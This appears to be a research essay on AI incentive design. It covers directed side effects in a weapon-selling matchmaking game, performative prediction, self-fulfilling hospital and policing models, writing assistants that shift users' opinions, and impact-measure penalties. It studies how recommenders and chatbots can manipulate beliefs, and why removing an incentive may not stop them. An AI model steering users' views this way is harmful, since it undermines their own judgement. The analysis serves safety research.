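A system with no incentive to influence a delicate variable is safe only if the variable is stable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* compares a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if she fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. The comparison works if side effects are like fumbling. But someone might press the right spots for an unrelated reason, for instance because they are the most comfortable places to hold, and open the box without trying to.

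We can call a side effect *undirected* if the outputs that score best are no more likely to push W one way than the other, and *directed* if they tend to push it a particular way. If a manipulator would push W the same way, removing the incentive to influence it may not help much. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*.

### The flashy sword

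Their example is a mobile game that matches players with opponents and makes money when players buy weapons. One way to sell an expensive weapon is to match a new player with a better player who carries it. She loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. (Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for a method like this.)

The matching system's objective is the money she spends, and her ranking of the weapons is the delicate variable. Suppose the designers score each match by what she would have spent if her ranking had stayed as it was before the match, everything else being equal. This follows the method Carey and colleagues proposed for recommenders.

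The weapons are a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, which works exactly like the longsword but has far more lights and sound effects and a higher price, say $20 instead of $5. The player starts out knowing that the two swords are equally good. The system can match her with an expert who uses the longsword or an equally skilled one who uses the flashy sword. She learns from either match that a sword is useful, but only the match with the flashy sword makes her overrate it.

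If the system maximises real spending, it chooses the expert with the flashy sword, because she then spends $20 instead of $5. Under the new objective, both matches score $5. The system can work this out from its records, because players who lost to the longsword also learned that swords are useful, still thought the two swords equal, and bought the cheaper one. It no longer has a reason to prefer the flashy opponent. (It has no reason to avoid him either, since the scores are tied. Armstrong and Gorman say in a footnote that designs like this often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.)

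### The flashy mace

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also exactly as good as the longsword. Players use a mace differently from a sword, so someone who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one. Her skill and her ranking now change together:

| Opponent's weapon | Skill she picks up | Her ranking afterwards | What she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equally good | $5 |
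| Flashy mace | Mace | Mace is better | $20 |
| Flashy mace, with her old ranking put back | Mace | Equally good | Never observed |

The system needs the last row to score the mace match, but no player has ever been in that position. Two rules fit its data. If spending depends on her ranking, the missing figure is $5 and the design works. If it depends on which weapon she has learned to use, the missing figure is $20, and her skill serves as a *proxy* for her ranking, so the system pushes the mace just as it would have before the designers changed the objective.

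The system might also predict something in between. When two inputs always change together, a linear regression with a standard penalty on large weights splits the effect equally between them. It would attribute about half of the extra $15 to her skill and predict about $12.50 for the missing row, which is still more than $5. In this example, attributing any of the extra money to skill is enough to make the system choose the mace.

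Armstrong and Gorman argue that side effects usually favour the same outcome as manipulation. An action that raises spending by manipulating the player also changes other variables in ways that correlate with high spending. Restoring her original ranking may weaken this correlation, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear.

More data might not help, because the few real players who belong in the missing row are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are, so his ranking never changes, but who buys the mace because he likes how it looks. The system would then base its treatment of every player on this artist. Armstrong and Gorman expect that in realistic cases with this kind of dependence, the manipulation will continue, the system's behaviour will become unpredictable, or both.

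The designers could fill in the missing row with an experiment. After a random share of the mace matches, the game could show the player how much damage each weapon does. She would go back to ranking them equally but keep what she had learned about using a mace. If 30% of these players buy the mace anyway, because they now know how to use it, and the rest buy the longsword, the correct score for a mace match is 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $5 = $9.50.

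The system now has an accurate estimate, and it still chooses the mace because $9.50 is more than $5. It makes this choice because of the skill, and the player's false belief adds nothing to its score. But players who don't see the damage figures will end up overrating the mace, just as they would if the system were trying to mislead them.

The experiment can therefore correct a bad estimate, but it can't help when there are both legitimate and manipulative reasons for the same action. Carey and colleagues had warned about this in the section of their 2020 paper that proposed the recipe. They wrote that the lack of an incentive on a variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy could lead to the same decisions.

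The oracle that forecast company profits also had a directed side effect, even though no estimate was bad. Its honest forecasts raised the example company's profit, as manipulative forecasts would have.

### The replies

In the reply that announced the name "instrumental control incentive", Everitt and his co-authors conceded that such side effects are especially likely when the variable and the objective are statistically dependent, but defended the concept as a way to identify a system's instrumental goals.

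Armstrong replied that he thought the problem was more dangerous than that. He wrote that when the variables are dependent, the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected one, so the design doesn't seem to work as intended. The reply was that there may be "some interesting subtleties lurking there", but that part of the discussion ended without anyone working them out.

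The two sides seem to be right about different versions of the mace example. When the system correctly estimates $9.50, the reply describes the situation well, because teaching her the mace is the instrumental goal and her false belief is a side effect. When the system wrongly estimates $12.50 or $20, Armstrong's description is better. The designers' diagram has no path through her ranking, so a reviewer who checked only the diagram would miss that the system has learned to count the effect of her ranking as an effect of her skill.

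Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, objected to Armstrong and Gorman's diagram of the game, in which the choice of opponent affects spending only through the player's ranking and her knowledge of the game. Holtman pointed out that an opponent who won and stole all her possessions would also make her spend money to replace them. He added a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, and another between her knowledge and her ranking. He also couldn't tell whether the example was meant to show that the player spends too much or that the system changes her ranking.

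With the diagram redrawn, Holtman suggested treating her knowledge the same way as her ranking. If the system scores each match as if she had neither learned anything nor changed her mind, the mace loses its advantage in both versions of the example. But the designers have to identify and measure every proxy, and each one they add makes the system worse at earning money. Holtman acknowledged this and noted that choosing opponents at random would be a less cumbersome way to get the same result.

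He preferred to say that these designs *suppress* an incentive, because other routes to the same end may remain. He also called the remaining arrow from the posts to the user's opinions a clear warning that the system may change those opinions. Someone who replied to his comments on the recommender mainly agreed.

Holtman also doubted that anyone could build an accurate version for a real recommender. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning to predict clicks from users who each saw only one post, so that earlier posts couldn't affect the data. Holtman thought this would work but would leave much less data to learn from, which might make the recommendations much worse. Even with unlimited data, this method wouldn't solve the problem in the game, because a player loses the match, and changes her ranking, before she buys anything, whereas a user clicks on a post before reading it.

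A year later, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* treated Armstrong and Gorman's objection as a problem about stability. In its example, the content a user would find most interesting, given her current views, would also radicalise her. A recommender that looked only for interesting content would radicalise her without any incentive to do so. The paper leaves such cases to future work.

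### How large a directed side effect could be

The calculation below uses a simple model to show how the size of a directed side effect depends on the link between the system's score and its effect on W. It is not an experimental result.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate outputs and picks the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a score S and would have some effect Δ on W. We measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then we can write

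$$\Delta = rS + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Z,$$

where Z is also normal and has nothing to do with the score. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. Z plays no part in the choice, so it averages zero for the chosen output, and the expected effect is

$$E[\Delta_{\text{chosen}}] = 3.24\,r.$$

The expected effect is 0 if r = 0 and about 0.97 standard deviations if r = 0.3. A manipulator that ignored the score and picked the output with the largest effect on W would have an expected effect of 3.24 standard deviations. In this model, r is therefore the share of the manipulator's effect that a system with no incentive to influence W still produces.

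That share stays the same however many candidates there are, but the effect itself grows:

| Correlation r | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 1 (picks by effect on W) | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.86 |

A company that improves its system by letting it search through more candidates will therefore also increase any directed side effect.

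The model also gives an idea of how much removing an incentive achieves. Suppose a recommender benefits from changing opinions, so it picks the post with the highest S + 0.5Δ. If r = 0, removing the incentive reduces its expected effect from 1.45 to 0. If r = 0.3, removing the incentive reduces the expected effect from 2.08 to 0.97, which is a large improvement but leaves nearly half of the effect.

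The difference between directed and undirected side effects becomes much larger when a system makes many choices for the same person. Suppose the posts' effects on a user's opinion have a standard deviation of 0.01 points on a five-point scale, the system picks the best of 1,000 posts 100 times, and the effects add up.

- **r = 0:** Her opinion shifts by 0 on average. It typically drifts about 0.1 points one way or the other, because the pushes mostly cancel out.
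- **r = 0.3:** Her opinion shifts by about 0.97 points in one direction.
- **A deliberate manipulator:** Her opinion shifts by about 3.24 points, most of the length of the scale. Real opinions would probably stop moving well before that.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. This is a reason to worry less about undirected side effects, but it is less reassuring about a recommender that pulls people in the same direction every day.

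The model's assumptions could make the real effect smaller or larger:

- The candidates are independent. If the system's 1,000 outputs are mostly variations on a few ideas, it is really choosing from far fewer, and the effect is smaller.
- The average candidate has no effect on W compared with the baseline. If every available post pushes opinions the same way, the choice among them adds to an effect that is already there.
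- The link between score and effect is equally strong at every level of the score. It might instead be absent among ordinary posts and strong among the most gripping ones, and then a correlation measured on ordinary posts would badly understate the problem.

The correlation can also be negative. If the posts people most want to read tend to make them less extreme, a system that picks by interest will reduce extremism even though it has no incentive to.

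### Estimating the correlation

An assessor could estimate r by recording the system's scores for a few hundred candidate outputs, showing each output to a randomly chosen group of people, and measuring how far W moves in each group. The estimate is the correlation across outputs between the scores and the measured effects.

Noise makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Suppose, as before, that the standard deviation is 0.5 points for people's opinions and 0.01 points for the posts' effects. Even with 2,500 people for each post, half of the variation in the measured effects would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.21. Measuring 200 posts this way would take half a million people.

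Measuring the effect of the system's choices directly takes fewer resources than estimating r. The assessor gives one randomly assigned group the system's top pick and another a random candidate from the same list. With r = 0.3, the groups would differ by about 0.01 points, and an assessor would need roughly 42,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This comparison also doesn't assume that scores and effects are normally distributed, and it tests the outputs that people would see.

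A longer trial would need far fewer people. If the system made 100 choices for each person and the effects added up, the groups would end up about a point apart, and a few dozen people would be enough to detect the difference. An assessor who tests only single outputs could easily miss an effect that would noticeably change the views of people who use the system for months.

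## How large the effects of predictors and assistants have been

The effect of a predictor can also build up through its own training data. Companies often retrain predictors on recent records, which already reflect how people acted on earlier forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

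### A forecast that doubles what it predicts

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that one video would get 10,000 hours of viewing a week without any promotion, and that promotion adds half an hour of viewing for every hour in the forecast. In thousands of hours,

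$$\text{viewing} = 10 + 0.5 \times \text{forecast}.$$

The platform fits its first forecast to weeks when it promoted nothing, and correctly gets 10. It then promotes the video based on that forecast, and viewing rises to 15. The next fit gives a forecast of 15, which raises viewing to 17.5, and the one after that gives 17.5, which raises viewing to 18.75. Forecasts and viewing approach 20 but don't pass it, because a forecast of 20 produces viewing of 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it produces gives back the same model, so 20 is the stable point.

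Viewing has doubled, although the forecaster never had a control incentive on it. Each fit minimises the error on past weeks, and no new forecast can change how much people watched then. The platform's staff might not notice anything wrong, because the forecasts become more accurate as the effect grows. The first is too low by 5, the next by 2.5 and the next by 1.25.

The size of the effect depends on the feedback b, which is 0.5 in this example:

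| Feedback b | First three forecasts | After many refits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1 | Settles at 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4 | Keeps growing |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10 | Alternates for ever |

Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by b, so the forecasts settle only if b lies between −1 and 1. (Real viewing can't keep growing, since people run out of hours, and b would fall as they did.)

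Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition. Refitting converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most its distribution can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. Each fit minimises a measure of error called the *loss*. γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the viewing example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, which agrees with the table.

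If the condition fails, refitting may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. A navigation app could have this problem if every driver took whichever road it predicted would be clear.

The condition guarantees only that the forecasts will settle. A feedback of 0.9 satisfies it and still multiplies viewing by ten, so a reviewer can infer little about how much a model has changed viewing from a company's statement that the model has converged.

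The sequence of refits can be more informative, because Hardt shows that two consecutive updates are enough to work out the feedback in this kind of linear model. The forecasts 10, 15 and 17.5 rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so the feedback b is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. Viewing without any promotion would be 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. A reviewer could get this baseline from the company's logs without asking the company to turn the system off. But the method assumes that nothing else changed between the fits. If the video was also becoming more popular by itself, the calculation could not separate the two effects.

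Feedback can also change which videos do best. Suppose another video would get only 8,000 hours by itself but responds more to promotion, with b = 0.7. Its stable point is 8,000 / 0.3, or about 26,700 hours, so it overtakes the video that people would otherwise have watched more.

### How much an incentive would add

A forecaster that accounted for its own influence would have a control incentive. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points.

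- **First forecast.** A predictor fitted to the original coin forecasts 70%, and the chance of heads rises to 74%.
- **After refitting.** The forecast settles at 75%, and the chance of heads is also 75%.
- **With the incentive.** A predictor that minimises its squared error on the outcomes it causes forecasts 83%, and the chance of heads rises to about 77%.

The predictor with the incentive makes a forecast that is off by nearly 7 points because this makes the coin land heads more often, and such a coin is easier to predict. It moves the chance of heads 6.7 points from the original 70%, while the refitted predictor without the incentive moves it 5 points, so removing the incentive removes only a quarter of the effect.

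The incentive matters even less when the influence is weaker. If each point in the forecast added only 0.02 points to the chance of heads, the coin would move 0.42 points with the incentive and 0.41 without it. In a related result, Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of losses, the distance between a stable model and the model that does best on the outcomes it causes is at most proportional to ε. So when forecasts influence the world only weakly, nearly all of their effect may be a side effect that would occur without the incentive.

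Refitting can even do all the work of an incentive. The oracle with an incentive in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example would have raised a company's profit from 6 to 10.5. An honest forecaster that the designers kept refitting on public results would raise it to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5 as well. (A counterfactual oracle avoids this, because it learns only from cases where nobody read the answer.)

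These examples all concern systems that publish a single number. A chatbot can choose among many arguments, so an incentive might affect its output far more.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use predictions to decide whom to treat, and a self-fulfilling prediction there can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

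Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind. When the hospital treated them all, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients were alive after six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-tumour patients' survival, but only 20 of the fast-tumour patients live that long without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 extra deaths within six months.

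Researchers often judge such a model by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rose from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.71 under the new one because the gap between the two groups widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They also simulated many combinations of treatment effects and found harmful cases without extreme assumptions, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so they showed that the problem is possible without showing how common it is.

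The AUC would also rise if the hospital had previously treated no one and began treating patients with a good prognosis, but those patients would be better off. Someone who sees only the AUC can't tell this case from the harmful one.

*Calibration* is more useful for judging whether a model has had an effect. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% for the fast-tumour patients, but only 20% now survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it, then either nobody's treatment changed or treatment changed only for patients for whom the change made no difference. A model can lose calibration for other reasons, such as a new mix of patients, but a model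 that stays calibrated has probably not affected survival much.

Refitting can destroy this evidence. If the hospital updates the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% for the fast-tumour patients and be calibrated again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure, so doctors don't offer them a form of life support reserved for patients with at least a 10% chance. More of them die, and the refitted model predicts a 0% chance. A reviewer should therefore compare the old model's predictions with the new records before anyone refits it.

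### What happened to real patients

Evidence about doctors' predictions suggests how large such effects might be. When someone is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm their prediction. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at a single centre. For 1,431 of them, nobody could be sure what continued treatment would have achieved. Most of these patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest had died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their care.

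Small groups of experts reviewed each of these cases and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive with continued treatment:

- At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%).
- All the experts put it at 1% or more in 227 cases (16%).
- At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 203 cases (14%).

The typical estimate was below 1%, and the experts often disagreed. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. So we can't tell from the study how many patients would have recovered. But a model trained on this hospital's records would learn from all 1,431 deaths as though none of these patients could have lived.

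*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports contrary evidence from patients whose doctors continued life support despite poor test results. These patients left hospital still unresponsive, and the researchers who followed them found no unexpected late recoveries. But the doctors usually waited at least seven days before deciding, while in Elmer and colleagues' study, withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis typically came 76 hours after the arrest. Self-fulfilling predictions are probably less of a danger when doctors wait longer to act on them.

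A predictor can also help patients without having any incentive to do so. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in five hospitals of an alert that warns clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other differences, mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Nobody randomised response times, so some of this difference may have come from the kinds of patients or wards that got a quick response.

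The same source describes a test of a different, widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. That model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It probably had a smaller effect on patients, since clinicians can't act on warnings they don't receive and may ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a helpful alert can look inaccurate because clinicians prevent what it predicted. A large, beneficial effect would therefore lower the alert's measured accuracy, and a hospital might turn it off. In the viewing example, by contrast, accuracy improved as the effect grew.

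### Police patrols

Police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen. They send patrols there, and the crimes the patrols find go into the software's records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one new incident there. After 100 days, the totals are 160 and 40, so the first district's share of recorded incidents has grown from 60% to 80%.

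Reports from residents slow this down. If residents of each district also report one incident a day, the totals after 100 days are 260 and 140. The first district's share is then 65%, but the patrol still goes there every day.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a more careful mathematical model to prove that police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. It also finds that residents' reports weaken this feedback but don't remove it. The paper proposes changing the data that goes into the software so that it can learn the true rates. In the two districts, for example, the police could count incidents per patrol instead of total incidents, as long as they sent some patrols to both.

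*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's work on PredPol, a popular program of this kind. They found that it identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots, which could lead to more arrests there and so to more records for the program to learn from. Their finding is evidence of where the software would send police, and Ensign and colleagues' proof is about a model of a city, so neither measures how many extra arrests the software caused in a real one.

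A program that predicts recorded crime has no control incentive on patrols if its developers fit it to past records. Selection could still produce one if a police force chose between competing programs by how many crimes its patrols found in the places each program predicted.

### People who change their minds after seeing a prediction

Effects are easier to measure in experiments, where researchers can control what each person sees. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed.

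The algorithm only classified faces, and nothing in the task rewarded it for persuading people, so this is a fairly clear case of influence without an incentive. The effect was large, but people had little reason to defend these judgements. It can be sensible to change your mind about a difficult picture when a trained system disagrees, and we shouldn't expect people to give up a third of their political opinions as easily.

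*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two had an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had prompted to argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for the assistant's side in their posts.

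Their stated views also shifted. In a survey after the task, 35% of the people who wrote without help said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for it. The average shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation for either assistant, which is a small change for one person but a 10-point difference between the groups.

Convenience explains only part of the shift in the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and fully accepted suggestions made up 11.5%. The assistants affected the posts more when people wrote quickly, but the effect was still significant for those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

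Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% said so, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

The survey came soon after the writing, so we don't know how long the shift lasted. The experiment also covered only one topic, and the researchers didn't measure participants' opinions beforehand. They instead asked participants afterwards what they had previously thought, and the assistant seems to have shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

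Later work has produced similar results, but not consistently. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fisher and co-authors, in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and how they allocated resources, and a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and co-authors, in which biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's attitudes, often without their noticing. But it describes earlier findings as mixed on whether an assistant's bias passes into the text people write with it. People in online experiments, including those in the group meant to work without help, may also be using AI tools outside the study, which could make an effect look smaller than it is.

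An assistant may influence people partly by changing the order in which they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading and judging suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed the assistant's ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

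### Whether these assistants were free of the incentive

In the social media experiment, the researchers chose the slant and wrote it into the prompt. The model's suggestions would have been the same whether or not anyone's survey answers changed, so it had no control incentive on those answers. But the researchers wanted to find out whether they could shift people's views, and a company could do the same. If it kept whichever prompt shifted views most, the company and its assistant together would have the incentive, even if the assistant alone didn't.

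Ordinary assistants can also have a slant that nobody requested. *IssueBench* (2025) tests models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, which combine 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of request. The models had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. Users are therefore less likely to avoid a bias by switching assistants, and the biases of different assistants are less likely to cancel out across a population. IssueBench measures what the models write, not whether it changes anyone's opinion.

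These biases may still involve an incentive. Developers often train chatbots partly on people's ratings. If a user who comes round to the chatbot's view then rates its reply more highly, there is a path from the reply through her opinion to the rating, so the diagram admits a control incentive on her opinion. *Who's in Charge?* found that a preference model sometimes favoured replies that weaken people's reliance on their own judgement, which is one reason to take this possibility seriously. If the people who rate replies during training differ from the people who later use the chatbot, it may still have learned to write replies that change minds, even though changing a particular user's mind no longer leads to a higher rating.

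Researchers could test whether a model's training on ratings rewarded persuasion by comparing the model before and after that training, with the same prompts and the same kind of readers. If the later version shifted opinions more, that would be evidence that it did, although the later version might just be a better writer.

### Texts that become more alike

Assistants can change how people write even when the topic is not political. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews several studies of this:

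- Writing with different assistants made essays more or less alike, depending on how varied the assistants' suggestions were.
- Suggestions that leaned positive led people to write more positive reviews, and suggestions that leaned negative did the opposite.
- Indian authors who wrote with an AI system described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms, closer to Western norms.

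The suggestions can have this effect because they are likely continuations of the text, and likely continuations are by definition common ones. No one has to prefer Western descriptions of Indian festivals for this to happen.

An autocomplete system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. If its developers keep tuning it to increase the share of suggestions that people accept, and count acceptances over months, then users who have picked up its phrases will accept more of them. Whether its influence on users' writing is a side effect or the result of a control incentive therefore depends on whether the developers count later acceptances, which people can't tell by comparing texts.

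AI models tend towards particular word choices, tones and rhetorical patterns, and their help may change how readers see a writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how readers perceive people who write with AI and what they take those people's opinions to be. Readers of a person's AI-assisted letters might come to believe that she holds different opinions, even if her own views stay the same. Since hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft text, a small distortion could noticeably change what people think the public believes.

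AI-assisted text can also enter the training data of later assistants, so slant can build up as in the viewing example. Suppose that tuning gives each new assistant 1 unit of slant, and that half of its training text carries the full slant of the previous assistant. The slant then goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and settles at 2. If only a tenth of the text carried it, the slant would settle at about 1.1. The social media experiment suggests that writers adopt only part of an assistant's slant, so the true feedback may be closer to a tenth than to a half. None of the experiments above measured it.

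Theoretical results on the stability of models that learn from their own text are fairly encouraging. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated text in the training data is small enough. Hardt also works out when the influence of the first model disappears. Neither result implies that a slant would disappear if developers added it again with each new model.

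### Told to persuade or told only to help

Measuring how much deliberate persuasion adds requires comparing an assistant told to persuade with one told only to help, and many experiments don't include both. The social media experiment compared two slanted assistants with no assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having help. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants either discussed a topic in policy, finance or health with a model told to argue for one side, or read information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, but not how much a model with no side to argue for would have moved people.

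*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) has a more suitable design. Its 233 participants made financial or emotional decisions with a neutral assistant, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one that also had a set of psychological strategies. The overall conclusion was that people are susceptible to manipulation. Participants also reported whether they had noticed signs of influence, such as a hidden motive. Their answers differed significantly between the three assistants for financial decisions but not for emotional ones, so people may find it harder to tell a manipulative assistant from a neutral one when the subject is personal.

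Even this design measures the effect of instructions, not of training. A model told to manipulate someone draws on what it learned about manipulation from human text, whereas a model trained for months on whether people changed their minds might be much better at it. If so, the measured gap between the two assistants underestimates what an incentive could add. The neutral assistant may also have a slant, even though it was told only to help.

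In Shu and colleagues' history experiment, the default GPT-4o summaries had an estimated effect roughly half as large as that of summaries prompted to lean liberal, with both measured against Wikipedia. But the effect of the default summaries is uncertain enough that the true ratio could be close to zero. The prompt also asked for a liberal slant, not for the summary that would change the most minds.

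## Limiting a system's effects, and the incentive this creates

Designers who find that a tool moves people's opinions too far can charge the system for doing so. They subtract a penalty from its objective, and the penalty grows with the distance between the delicate variable W and a baseline value $\bar W$:

$$U - \lambda \cdot \delta(W, \bar W).$$

Here δ is the distance and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. AI safety researchers call this kind of penalty an *impact measure*. Unlike a path-specific objective, it penalizes side effects.

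In the original cat and panda example, five panda posts get 2.0 clicks and change the opinions of 40% of users, while five cat posts get 0.97 clicks and change nobody's. Suppose the cat posts are the baseline and the score drops by λ clicks for each changed opinion. The panda posts then score 2.0 − 0.4λ, so the recommender stops choosing them once λ exceeds (2.0 − 0.97) / 0.4, or about 2.6. Mixing the two kinds of post doesn't help. For example, one cat post followed by four panda posts gets 1.3 clicks and changes 20% of opinions, so it outscores the cat posts only if λ is below about 1.7.

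A penalty also works in the version of the example where a path-specific objective failed because indifferent users clicked on the first panda post 55% of the time. The panda posts get 2.75 real clicks, so the recommender drops them once λ exceeds (2.75 − 0.97) / 0.55, or about 3.2.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this calculation. For each output, they take the ratio of the system's gain over the baseline to the output's distance from the baseline. If λ is at least as large as the biggest of these ratios, the system always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that every other output has a nonzero distance from the baseline. No value of λ will discourage harm that the distance doesn't measure.

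### What the penalty measures

The designers of the panda recommender knew which variable to protect. Impact measures were originally developed for a harder problem, in which nobody can list everything a powerful system might damage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as getting a system to do its task and "do nothing else", and says that a formal definition is elusive.

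Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on as their baseline. To make that world a real possibility, the designers could send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They would then choose billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values v:

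$$R = \max_v |P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off})|.$$

The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these variables. Nobody has to measure them, because the system estimates the probabilities itself.

Measuring impact with probabilities excludes accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. This helps determine his vote, which decides a close election. They don't count this as a high impact, since any small event could have swung that election. A steady push on voters in one direction would count, because it makes one result predictably more likely.

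Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they doubt that designers could safely find the right penalty weight by trial and error. If designers started with a weight so high that the AI did nothing and lowered it until the AI became useful, one small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the panda example, the recommender similarly jumps from changing nobody's opinion at any weight above 2.6 to changing 40% of opinions just below that.

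Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the options that an action closes off. Let R(x; s) say how easily an agent could get from situation x to situation s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss over all situations s, compared with the baseline:

$$\delta(w, \bar w) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max(R(\bar w; s) - R(w; s), 0).$$

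For example, if an action makes four out of ten situations unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. Breaking a vase makes every situation that contains the intact vase unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more unreachable. An agent that makes omelettes will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

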